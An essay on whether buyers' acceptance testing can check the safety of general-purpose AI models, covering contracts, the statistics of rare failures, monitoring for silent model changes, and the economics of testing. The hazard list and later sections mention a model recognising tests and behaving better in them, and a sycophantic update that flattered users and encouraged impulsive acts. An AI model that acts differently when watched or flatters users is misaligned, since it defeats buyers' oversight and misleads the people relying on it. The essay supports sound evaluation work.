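# Can Buyers' Acceptance Testing Act as a Safety Check on General-Purpose AI Models?

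## What acceptance testing is and what an AI buyer receives

A general-purpose AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, can do many kinds of task, and its developer sells it without a fixed use in mind. Hospitals, government agencies and firms pay for such models and use them to draft letters, summarise files, write code or take notes. The buyer is the organisation that pays for an AI system and uses it. The developer is the company that trains the model. The vendor is the company that sells the system to the buyer, which is sometimes the developer but often a firm that builds on the developer's model.

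Buyers of costly equipment and software often decide whether to take delivery by running an acceptance test, which has pass criteria set in advance. *Acceptance Testing*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, says such a test checks whether the delivered system does its job under the conditions it will face in service. The tests programmers run on their own code as they write it look for internal errors instead.

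A buyer that rejects a faulty AI system protects itself. If enough buyers did so, developers might build safer models, and purchasing would work as a form of oversight. This broader effect depends on what buyers can find out, what they do about it, and whether developers care.

### The steps in an ordinary contract

A British contract sets out the procedure in unusual detail. The Department for Work and Pensions' agreement with a supplier, Route 101, dated 7 May 2025, used the UK Government's *Model Services Contract*, a template for complex, high-risk services worth more than £20 million. The testing rules are in the UK Government's *Schedule 14 (Testing Procedures)* (2023).

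The process starts with a set of requirements for what the service must do. The supplier then drafts a test plan, normally at least 20 working days before testing starts. For each test, the plan lists the requirement being tested, the test's project stage and the success criteria. The department must approve the plan. Next, the supplier describes the test data, including how closely they resemble live operational data, and records the results it expects.

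The supplier then runs the tests. The department sends witnesses, who can inspect the documents, log defects and write their own reports, but may not run any tests themselves. So even under a contract this careful, the buyer mostly checks the supplier's testing.

Every departure from the requirements goes into a log with a grade from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers unrecoverable faults, such as data loss. Level 2 covers serious faults with no practical workaround, level 3 covers similar faults that have one, and levels 4 and 5 cover smaller problems. If the faults leave the criteria unmet, the department can issue a certificate on condition that the supplier repairs them, or allow more time and a retest. A failure that threatens a project milestone counts as a formal default.

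The supplier can invoice for a milestone only after the department has issued a certificate for it. The department must refuse the certificate if even one level 1 or 2 fault remains open. Less serious faults prevent certification only if they exceed an agreed number, and even then the department may accept the work on the basis of a repair plan. The department keeps the right to reject the work after signing a certificate.

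American federal purchasing rules follow the same logic. Under FAR's *Part 46* (2026), the quality chapter of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an official ordinarily gives the seller a chance to correct a fault. If that cannot happen on schedule, the official ordinarily rejects anything with a critical or major fault. For reasons such as economy or urgency, the official may instead accept the faulty goods at a reduced price, after considering technical staff's advice on whether they are safe to use. When acceptance is conditional, the government holds back enough money to cover the repairs. Some buyers routinely hold money back at every stage. In the sample figures of VITA's *Milestone Deliverable Template*, from Virginia's state technology agency, the state holds back $54,000 of a $270,000 payment.

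Doing nothing can also amount to a decision. Under the sale-of-goods statute that the Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 11, §2-606. What constitutes acceptance of goods* sets out, a buyer who has had a reasonable opportunity to inspect goods and does not effectively reject them has accepted them. (A subscription to an online model may well not count as "goods", so the rule is a guide to the usual logic of sales more than to AI contracts.)

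Demonstrations, pilots, certification and monitoring resemble acceptance testing but are different activities. In a demonstration, the seller picks the examples. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* points out that a demonstration can show a product working under selected conditions but not how often it fails outside them. A pilot is a limited trial in real work before full use. It can supply excellent evidence, but it tends to turn into deployment unless someone has decided beforehand what result would stop the purchase. Certification is a statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a published standard, which may have little to do with the buyer's task. TAIRC gives the example of a security authorisation, which is no evidence that a model is accurate. Monitoring comes after acceptance, when the buyer has already paid and staff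 have come to rely on the system.

### Four ways to buy a model

The British procedure assumes that a supplier builds something to the buyer's requirements and hands it over. Purchases of general-purpose models rarely work that way, and they vary considerably.

The simplest form is direct access through an interface, in which the buyer's software sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. Testers call this black-box access because the buyer can choose inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's internals or training. Standard terms include very few guarantees. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the service comes "as is", with no warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose or that outputs are accurate. The customer must evaluate whether outputs suit its use. Liability for most claims is capped at the fees for the previous 12 months. Anthropic can end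 the arrangement with 30 days' notice, and the customer can leave at any time.

OpenAI went slightly further in its May 2025 services agreement, which it has since replaced. It warranted that the service would conform in all material respects to OpenAI's own documentation, but expressly did not warrant that the service would meet the customer's requirements or that OpenAI would correct defects. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements*, an entry in a tracker of companies' terms, records the same disclaimer in OpenAI's later business terms. The tracker lists clauses of this type for 292 of the 352 platforms it follows, so AI developers are not unusual in using them. Large customers may well negotiate better terms, but a clinic that signs up online will not.

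The model a buyer receives is also temporary. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. The company gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but sometimes only about two weeks for previews. It advises customers to run representative requests on the old model and its replacement and compare the results. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. A buyer that accepts a model, in the ordinary sense of the word, may therefore have to decide again within a year or two, on the developer's timetable.

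A second form of purchase is another vendor's product that contains a model. That vendor may be willing to sign a proper acceptance clause. TAIRC notes that a reseller may add moderation controls and an integrator may add components that retrieve or rank documents, any of which can change performance. The vendor can adjust these additions or switch to a different developer's model, but it usually cannot retrain the model. If it bought access on standard terms, it also has no warranty of fitness to pass on. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer that built an application even had to cover OpenAI against third-party claims related to that application.

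Sometimes a vendor adds an AI feature to software the buyer already owns, so there is no purchase. After a 2026 procurement workshop, the British technology trade association techUK reported (via wired-gov) that vendors regularly activate AI within products already under contract. Some buyers do not know this has happened, and often nothing in the contract governs it. This is the worst case for acceptance testing, because the buyer accepted the product years ago and no new delivery prompts a test. The buyer can switch the feature off if the vendor provides a way to do so. Otherwise, it can refuse the feature only by abandoning the whole product, which is barely an option for something like a records system.

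The last form is downloadable weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. A buyer that runs the file on its own machines can test for as long as it likes and inspect the model's internals, and the file will not change unless the buyer changes it. In these respects, this form is the closest to goods delivered under an ordinary contract. But the licence typically disclaims every warranty, and the weights are often free, so a buyer that rejects the model has no payment to withhold and the developer may never learn of the decision.

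### Why "meets the specification" is hard to define

An acceptance test checks a system against acceptance criteria, which ISTQB, an international body for software testers' qualifications, defines as what the system must satisfy for a customer to accept it. A payroll program's criteria follow from its requirements, such as the figure it must print for given hours and a given tax code. A general-purpose model has no comparable list, because its developer did not build it for a particular task. The documentation that OpenAI promised to match in 2025 is no substitute, because a model can conform to a description of its interface and still summarize a patient's visit badly.

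So the buyer has to write the specification, and must first decide what it covers. TAIRC considers "access to an advanced language model" an inadequate description. The record should name the model version, the instructions and filters around it, the sources it can search, and the task, because TAIRC treats the model in a particular system doing a defined job as the thing to assess. In its guide for public buyers of AI, the Open Contracting Partnership asks whether the agency knows what level of performance is "good enough" for its own use.

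A hospital might want an assistant that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. Two competent doctors would write different notes of the same visit, so the hospital cannot compare a draft with one right answer. The assistant may also produce different drafts from the same recording. A sensible acceptance criterion therefore has to be a failure rate, the share of uses in which the system does something the buyer has defined as unacceptable. The buyer needs that definition because an overall accuracy score would give a missing symptom the same weight as an invented drug allergy.

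Existing schemes for grading faults only partly help. Suppose one draft note in 500 contains an invented allergy. The levels in the British schedule depend largely on whether the fault stops the system working and whether a workaround exists. If "the doctor reads the draft before signing" counts as a practicable workaround, the invented allergy is at worst a level 3 fault, and the hospital could pay in full. The American rules put more weight on danger. Under them, a fault is critical if it is likely to create unsafe conditions for people who depend on the product, so the same allergy looks like grounds for rejection. Both readings are reasonable, and choosing between them depends on how carefully tired doctors read drafts, which is a fact about the hospital as much as about the model.

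Under the American procurement rules (the FAR), complex items have qualities "not wholly visible in the end item", and buyers must establish those qualities through measurements and controls along the way, including during manufacture. A trained model seems to be a clear case. For commercial products, however, officials under the same rules rely by default on the seller's own quality assurance until the seller presents the product for acceptance, which for a model happens after training has ended.

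### Five classes of hazard

Whether a model is safe is too broad a question for any buyer's test to answer. It helps to divide the possible harms by how a buyer would notice them, if at all.

1. Failure in the buyer's own task. The assistant leaves out a symptom or records the wrong dose. The buyer has the cases and the expertise, so an acceptance test is at its strongest here.
2. Security and data-handling faults. An outsider tricks the system into revealing records, or the vendor stores them somewhere the buyer never agreed to. Some of this yields to technical testing, but much of it happens on servers that the buyer cannot see, and it has to rely on documents and audits.
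3. Rare severe failures. A fault that appears once in 10,000 notes and could kill a patient will probably not show up in a trial of a few hundred.
4. Behaviour that differs between test and use. The vendor may have tuned the product to the test, or replaced the model afterwards. The model may also be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently when it is not.
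5. Harm outside the buyer's use. Another customer uses the same model to plan a cyberattack, or something goes wrong inside the developer's company before the model is on sale. Nothing in the hospital's consultations bears on either.

A buyer might test for some of the harm outside its own use by attacking the model's safeguards to see whether they hold. It would first need to check whether its contract allows this. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbade customers to bypass the service's protective measures and stated no exception for testing.

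### Detection, refusal and influence

A buyer's test acts as a check on developers only if three things happen. The test must find the fault (detection), the buyer must respond by rejecting the system or insisting on repairs (refusal), and the developer must change what it does as a result (influence).

The hospital with the note-writing assistant shows how each of these can fail. It has good reasons to want the product. Canada Health Infoway (2026), a federally funded digital health body, reported meaningful benefits for primary care clinicians after six months of its national programme for such assistants, known as AI scribes. The hospital also has reasons to be careful. Sandle (2026), in *AI scribes promise relief for clinicians*, warned of subtle but significant errors in records. Friesen (2026), in *The AI procurement question hiding in your doctor’s office*, reported one expert's advice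 that patients ask their doctors where their data is stored. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, urged patients to decline the use of AI scribes.

Suppose the hospital tests the assistant on 300 recorded consultations and finds invented allergies in two of the drafts. The test has detected the problem, though a smaller or easier set of recordings might have missed it. For the test to work as a safety check, the hospital must then refuse the product, even though its doctors are asking for it and the budget is already approved. It may instead accept the product and tell the doctors to read the drafts more carefully.

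If the hospital does refuse the product, its patients are safer whatever anyone else does. But the hospital bought from a vendor rather than from the model's developer. The vendor may add a filter that catches invented allergies, or it may change nothing and sell to another hospital. The developer will change the model only if the vendor passes on the complaint and enough money or reputation is at stake.

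## What a limited test can show, and how long the result holds

The hospital that finds two invented allergies in 300 draft notes knows it has a problem. A test that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the system could be very good, or it could be fairly bad and have happened not to fail during the test. How much a clean result proves depends mostly on the number of cases tested.

### The rule of three

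Suppose a government agency receives 100,000 enquiries about benefits a month and wants a model to answer them. Before accepting the system, it picks 300 past enquiries at random, has staff check the model's answers, and finds none unacceptable.

If the true failure rate is p, each answer is acceptable with probability 1 − p, and if the cases are independent, all n answers are acceptable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The agency wants to know how high p could be before a clean run would be surprising. The usual threshold for surprise is 5%, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

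If a model passes all 300 test cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. At 100,000 enquiries a month, it could still give up to about 1,000 bad answers.

| Cases tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Bad answers a month still possible | Chance that the test exposes a fault with a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 | 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 3% |
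| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 | over 99.9% |

The true number of bad answers may be far below 1,000, or even zero, but the agency can't tell from this test. If the true rate were 1%, the agency would still get a clean result about one time in 20.

Small tests can catch common faults. If the system got one answer in 50 wrong, a test of 300 cases would have a 99.8% chance of catching at least one error. When a test finds failures, the same reasoning gives a higher bound of about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. The hospital found two invented allergies in 300 notes, an observed rate of 0.67%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.1%.

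A test that allows no failures can also reject good products. Suppose the agency requires 3,000 cases without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A system that fails once in 2,000 cases has half that failure rate, yet it would fail the test 78% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 28,000. A buyer that wants to avoid rejecting most adequate products has to run a larger test and allow a few failures.

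### When the 300 cases are not fair draws

The rule of three assumes that the grading is free of errors, that the cases are independent, and that they resemble the enquiries the system will get. Few real tests meet all three conditions.

If the person or program marking the answers notices only 80% of the bad ones, the 300 cases provide only as much evidence as 240 perfectly marked cases, and the bound rises to 1.25%, or 1,250 bad answers a month. This assumes that the misses are random. If the marker uses the same out-of-date benefit rates as the model, it will miss that error every time, and testing more cases will not help.

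Near-duplicate cases weaken the result even more. Writing realistic enquiries is slow, so a tester may write 30 templates and produce ten variants of each by changing the names, dates and sums. Variants of one template tend to pass or fail together. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information. It is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of cases, m is the number of variants per template and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, the 300 cases carry as much information as 158 independent ones, and up to about 1,900 bad answers a month remain possible. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 55 and the limit is about 5,500. If ρ is 1, they are 30 and 10,000. A test with no failures gives no way to estimate ρ, since every result is the same, so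 a cautious agency would use the number of templates as its sample size. If ρ is 0.5 and the marker catches 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to nearly 7%.

The test also cannot reveal how the system handles enquiries from kinds of people it left out. Suppose 10% of the 100,000 monthly enquiries come from people who write in a second language or live in unusual households, and the test set includes none of them. If the system fails on 5% of their enquiries, that adds 500 bad answers a month. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment into a prediction for another.

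Some users will try to make the system fail. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker does better by revising each prompt based on the last answer, so a failure rate measured on ordinary enquiries is a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed.

A fault can also have a narrow trigger. Suppose that one enquiry in 100,000 involves a combination of benefit and immigration status that always produces a wrong answer. A test of 300 random cases has a 0.3% chance of including such an enquiry, but the agency will receive one about once a month. The agency would have to test 300,000 random cases for a 95% chance of including one. Testers who know the benefit rules can write awkward cases and may find the fault with far fewer, though those cases can't be used to estimate the failure rate.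 And if a model can recognise a test and behaves better in one, a larger test of the same kind won't help.

### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

Engineers worked through a severe version of this problem in the 1990s. Aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation from some aircraft systems, and manufacturers were putting more and more software into those systems. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, uses the same formula as the rule of three to calculate how long testing would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, a tester running one copy would wait an expected 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years.

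Littlewood and Strigini derived a formula for an observer who starts with no information about a system's failure rate. If the system has run for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is t₀ / (t + t₀). When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so after a clean run there is only an even chance of another of the same length. For the agency, the formula gives a 50% chance that the next 300 answers will all be acceptable, and a 0.3% chance that a whole month's will be.

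An observer with good reasons for confidence in a system can start with more of it, but those reasons have to come from somewhere other than the test. In one example, someone who wants to claim after 1,000 hours of testing that a system typically runs for a million hours between failures must essentially have believed this before the test began.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around this, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones take longer and longer to appear. In figures Littlewood and Strigini gave from tests of a military-style command and control system, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Nearly 12 times as much testing produced less than a fourfold improvement. Any fix may also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repaired program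 was to run it for a long time again.

A benefits agency can accept a failure rate higher than one in a billion. One bad answer in 10,000 might be tolerable, and 30,000 test cases without a failure would support that rate. Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. By their figures, a system that gets one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test each one could show its first failure after about 16 months of testing, while a flight controller with ten inputs a second would need over a million years. Enquiries to a language model are closer to the first case because they are short and separate, and a computer can run thousands at the same time.

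Marking is the bottleneck. Butler and Finelli noted that someone must decide whether each output is right, which often takes longer than producing it. If a member of staff needs two minutes per answer, 300,000 answers take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. A second model could mark them much faster, but the result would be only as good as that model's judgement. Looking back two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about whether the marking could be trusted had become more important. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit, because they had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing the buyer can afford.

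A good reply to all this is that a buyer can keep collecting evidence after the system goes into use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote about what anyone can claim before a system has been in operation, and they accepted that some systems might start work under looser requirements. They described allowing this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence could not settle.

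Staged release could be very effective for the agency. Staff might read every answer to the first 3,000 enquiries, about a day's volume, before it goes out. If all are acceptable, the bound falls to 100 bad answers a month. If all are still acceptable after 30,000 enquiries, or about nine days, it falls to 10. The test largely matches actual use because these are real enquiries from the agency's own public, and staff can stop a bad answer before it harms anyone.

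The evidence gets weaker once staff stop reading the answers and the agency relies on complaints. If only one bad answer in 20 produces a complaint, a month with no complaints provides only as much evidence as checking 5,000 cases and finding no errors. Up to 60 bad answers a month could still be going out. The true reporting rate could be much lower, because someone wrongly told that she is not entitled to a benefit may never find out.

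### Changes to models already in service

Monitoring adds up only while the system stays the same, and developers change systems often.

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that looked beneficial separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's standard evaluations looked good, as did a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

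The rollout took place on 24 and 25 April, and the rollback began on 28 April and took about a day. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. A buyer that repeated its acceptance test monthly would probably have missed the episode. To catch it, the buyer would also have needed test cases that could reveal flattery, which OpenAI's own launch tests lacked.

A few months later, Anthropic had a quality problem that did not involve retraining a model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that three separate faults had intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses in August and early September. Simon Willison's weblog post *Anthropic* (2025) quoted the company's assurance that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality*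 (2025), shows that the company was still finding affected models on 12 September and closed the incident five days later. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). A 300-case test at that point would have included about 48 affected requests, compared with none in July.

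The 2026 case is perhaps more troubling for buyers, because the model's weights did not change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) covered problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Two further changes followed, each affecting different users at different times. One was an instruction to write less, which Anthropic added on 16 April and withdrew four days later after finding that it hurt code quality. Direct access to the model through the developer's interface was unaffected, and a buyer of the product that checked only the model's version would not have detected any of the changes. Anthropic said that the early reports were hard to tell apart from ordinary variation in feedback, and that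 it did not at first reproduce the problem in its evaluations or its own use of the product.

A buyer's retest has the same difficulty with noise. Suppose an update raises the agency's failure rate from 0.2% to 1%, and the agency reruns its 300 cases and treats two or more failures as an alarm. It will miss this fivefold increase about one time in five. If nothing has changed, it will still raise a false alarm in about one retest in eight.

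A developer's good record offers only modest comfort. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded n times out of n, and an observer who knows nothing else about it. The chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If five updates in a row have gone well, that leaves about one chance in seven that the next one won't. (OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.)

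Retirement at least comes with a date. Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days and OpenAI's six months for generally available models leave time for a retest, but not always much. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, as Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, noted. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals service, a tool for running tests on models, to close the same day. A buyer that had built its tests there would have had to rebuild them too. (A new US federal contract clause asks suppliers to provide a period of access to both the old model and its successor.)

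If the agency has kept its test cases and marking rules, 60 days is a workable period for testing a replacement. Marking 3,000 answers at two minutes each takes 100 hours. A replacement that fails the test is harder to deal with, because the agency then has only a few weeks to find another supplier or go back to answering the enquiries by hand.

### Whether a buyer can tell that the model has changed

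Retirement notices cover only changes that a developer or host announces. A company that hosts a model could also quietly replace it with a cheaper one or a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computation. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a customer with black-box access could detect such a replacement in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

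Asking the model what it is doesn't work well. Models can usually give their family name but not their size or whether they are quantised, and a hidden instruction from the host can often make them give a false answer. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish models from their own quantised copies by writing style, but accuracy stayed close to 50%, the same as guessing. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% when telling different models apart. A statistical comparison of outputs had some success with a large model, but did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

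How much an undetectable substitute matters can depend on the model and the test. Cai and colleagues found that quantising one 70-billion-parameter model lowered its score on a general knowledge test only from 78.2% to 77.8%. But a smaller model's score on a mathematics test fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. Even when an average score barely moves, the rate of rare failures may have changed, and those are the failures a buyer's acceptance test is least able to measure.

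Detecting a change is much easier than identifying the model, and it has become very cheap. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some services report the highest of these probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token back, and checked whether the average probabilities had shifted. In tests on models they had altered themselves, this method could detect a single step of further training. It would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

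They watched 189 endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve particular models) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected models with downloadable weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. Two of the hosting companies replied to questions but would not discuss the details, and two others did not reply. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, though companies differed widely. Microsoft's Azure had two changes on four endpoints, while OpenAI had none on 19 over a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the same rule of three, OpenAI's result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year.

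The method needs those reported probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to models, supplied them. In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues used a method that doesn't need them. They set the model to always pick its most probable token, which makes most prompts produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the output varies between them. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. The researchers found such prompts by sending very short random inputs three times each and keeping those whose outputs varied. They sampled each one 50 times as a reference, then checked it three times a day.

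Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed lasting changes. One of the eight changes matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a model made by the French developer Mistral to an entirely different model. The selection favoured cheap endpoints, so the rate for the most expensive models may well be lower. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about 52 cents a year on average.

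Unofficial resellers are a much worse risk. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They tested 24 endpoints from three such services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A public agency is unlikely to buy from such a seller knowingly, but it may not know where a small vendor gets its access. Passing a check once also doesn't show that a reseller will keep serving the right model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate the share of answers that come from a substitute when a reseller mixes them with answers from the real model.

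Stronger proof would require the host's cooperation. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can certify which software and which model weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced total output by less than 3% for a small model serving 64 requests at once. But the host has to install such a system and provide the certificates, and someone has to publish a reference fingerprint of the genuine model to compare them with.

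An alarm from any of the low-effort methods shows that outputs have shifted, but not whether the answers got better or worse. The agency must then decide how much of its earlier evidence still counts. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so a strict buyer would start counting again from zero. The lifetime of a version then limits what checking can establish. If staff check 1,000 answers a month and the system stays the same for a year, 12,000 clean answers lower the bound to 25 bad answers a month. If the vendor changes the system every two months, the agency never gets beyond 2,000 clean answers, and the bound never falls below 150. To lower it to 30, the agency would have to check 5,000 answers a month, which at two minutes each is roughly a full-time job.

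## Why buyers may test too little, and how purchasing power could help

Gathering firm evidence about rare errors could cost the benefits agency as much as one full-time salary. Whether the agency pays for it depends on how much the errors harm the agency itself, and many of them mostly harm other people.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show what can happen when only the seller knows how good the product is. In dollars, owners in the example value their cars at anything from nothing to $20,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. If buyers also knew each car's quality, every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But if buyers can't tell the cars apart and the going price is $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer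 is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, owners of the better cars stop selling, and the average car is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less than that price to a buyer, so nobody trades.

The market for AI hasn't collapsed. Buyers can see some of what they pay for, such as speed and fluent prose. Akerlof also noted that trade can go ahead when buyer and seller are equally unsure about each car. Buyers and vendors may be similarly unsure about rare failures of AI models, since vendors often don't know how often these occur either.

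His milder point about incentives does apply here. When buyers judge a product by the average of its group, the rewards for one seller's good quality go mainly to the group. Suppose one vendor of AI scribes spends $1 million to eliminate invented allergies from its product's notes, and its rival spends nothing. If hospitals can't tell the two products apart, both sell at the same price, and the careful vendor has paid to improve the reputation of AI scribes in general.

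Akerlof's remedies included guarantees, brand names and licensing. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but the standard terms for AI models disclaim most guarantees. With a brand, customers can retaliate by buying less from the company in future. This threat probably works well for faults that people notice. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. The threat works badly for faults that nobody traces back to the model.

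Some faults stay hidden even after years of use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) summarises the usual classification of goods. Buyers already know the quality of petrol. Clothes are a "search good" because buyers can inspect them before paying, and wine is an "experience good" because buyers learn its quality by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added "credence goods", whose quality buyers can't judge even afterwards. Repairs are a common example, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) notes that the customer's worry doesn't go away after the repair and the bill.

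The hazards of an AI model are spread across these categories:

- Failure in the buyer's own task is a search good for a hospital that tests. For one that doesn't, it is an experience good if doctors catch the mistakes and a credence good if they don't.
- Security and data handling are mostly credence goods. A hospital may never learn that a vendor stored its records in the wrong country.
- Rare severe failures depend on the buyer's size. A clinic that writes 5,000 notes a year would meet a one-in-10,000 fault about once every two years, and might take it for a doctor's slip. A national health service that writes millions of notes could spot the pattern, if somebody collected the reports.
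- Behaviour that differs between test and use makes inspection misleading. The buyer learns the truth from experience or not at all.
- Harm outside the buyer's use doesn't fit any of the categories. The hospital could know all about another customer's cyberattack and still have no commercial reason to act. Economists call this an external cost.

### When a test pays for itself

A buyer that looks only at its own costs will test if

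d × f × L > C

where d is the chance that the product has a serious defect, f is the chance that the test finds it, L is the loss the buyer itself would avoid by refusing the product, and C is the cost of the test.

The figures in this example are invented. A hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that a note-writing assistant has a fault that puts an invented allergy into one note in 500. A test of 350 notes has about a 50% chance of exposing such a fault. The test costs $40,000, made up of $5,000 for setup and $100 for each note that a doctor checks. If the faulty product goes into use, it will cause $4 million of damage. The hospital will bear a tenth of that, in lawsuits and extra work, and patients, their families and their insurers will bear the rest.

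| | Counting only the hospital's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the faulty product goes into use | $400,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Expected saving from a 350-note test | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of the test | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Net result | −$20,000 | +$160,000 |
| Expected saving from the first note checked | $80 | $800 |
| Best number of notes to check | 0 | About 1,040 |

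The last two rows show that a smaller test wouldn't be worth its cost to the hospital either. The first note has a 1 in 500 chance of exposing the fault if there is one, so checking it saves the hospital an expected 10% × 1/500 × $400,000, or $80, and costs $100. Every later note is worth slightly less, because an earlier one may already have exposed the fault. If the hospital counted everyone's losses, the first note would be worth $800, and the hospital would keep checking notes until the value of another one fell to $100, which happens after about 1,040 notes.

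The gap depends on who pays for the damage. If courts made the hospital compensate everyone in full, the two columns would match. A bank whose AI system moves the bank's own money already bears most of the loss, so it should test a lot. A benefits agency could be at the other extreme, since it may even save money when its system wrongly tells someone that she is not entitled to a payment.

For harm outside the buyer's use, L is close to zero, so hardly any test is cheap enough to be worth running.

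The formula also assumes that the buyer will act on what it finds. Refusing a product costs S, which includes finding a replacement, retraining staff and rewriting the software that connects to it. The buyer therefore saves only L − S. If leaving the product would cost the hospital in the example $500,000, it would rather accept a $400,000 loss, and even a free test would be worth nothing to it because the result couldn't change its decision. If everyone's losses are counted, refusal would still be worth $3.5 million. Buyers have good reason to test early, because switching costs are usually lowest before staff rely on a system. They are likely to be highest when a vendor adds an AI feature to software that the buyer has used for years.

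### Waiting for someone else's result

Buyers can be less willing to run tests because the results are easy to share. Suppose each of 20 larger hospitals has $1 million of its own at stake, with the other figures unchanged and no cost of refusing. The test now costs $40,000 and saves a hospital an expected $50,000, so any of them would run it if it were the only customer. But if each will hear about the others' results, each would prefer another hospital to pay for the test.

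Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the hospitals can't agree on who goes first and all follow the same strategy, each will be indifferent between testing and waiting when there is an 80% chance ($40,000 divided by $50,000) that none of the other 19 tests. This happens when each hospital has about a 1.2% chance of testing, which leaves a 79% chance that nobody tests.

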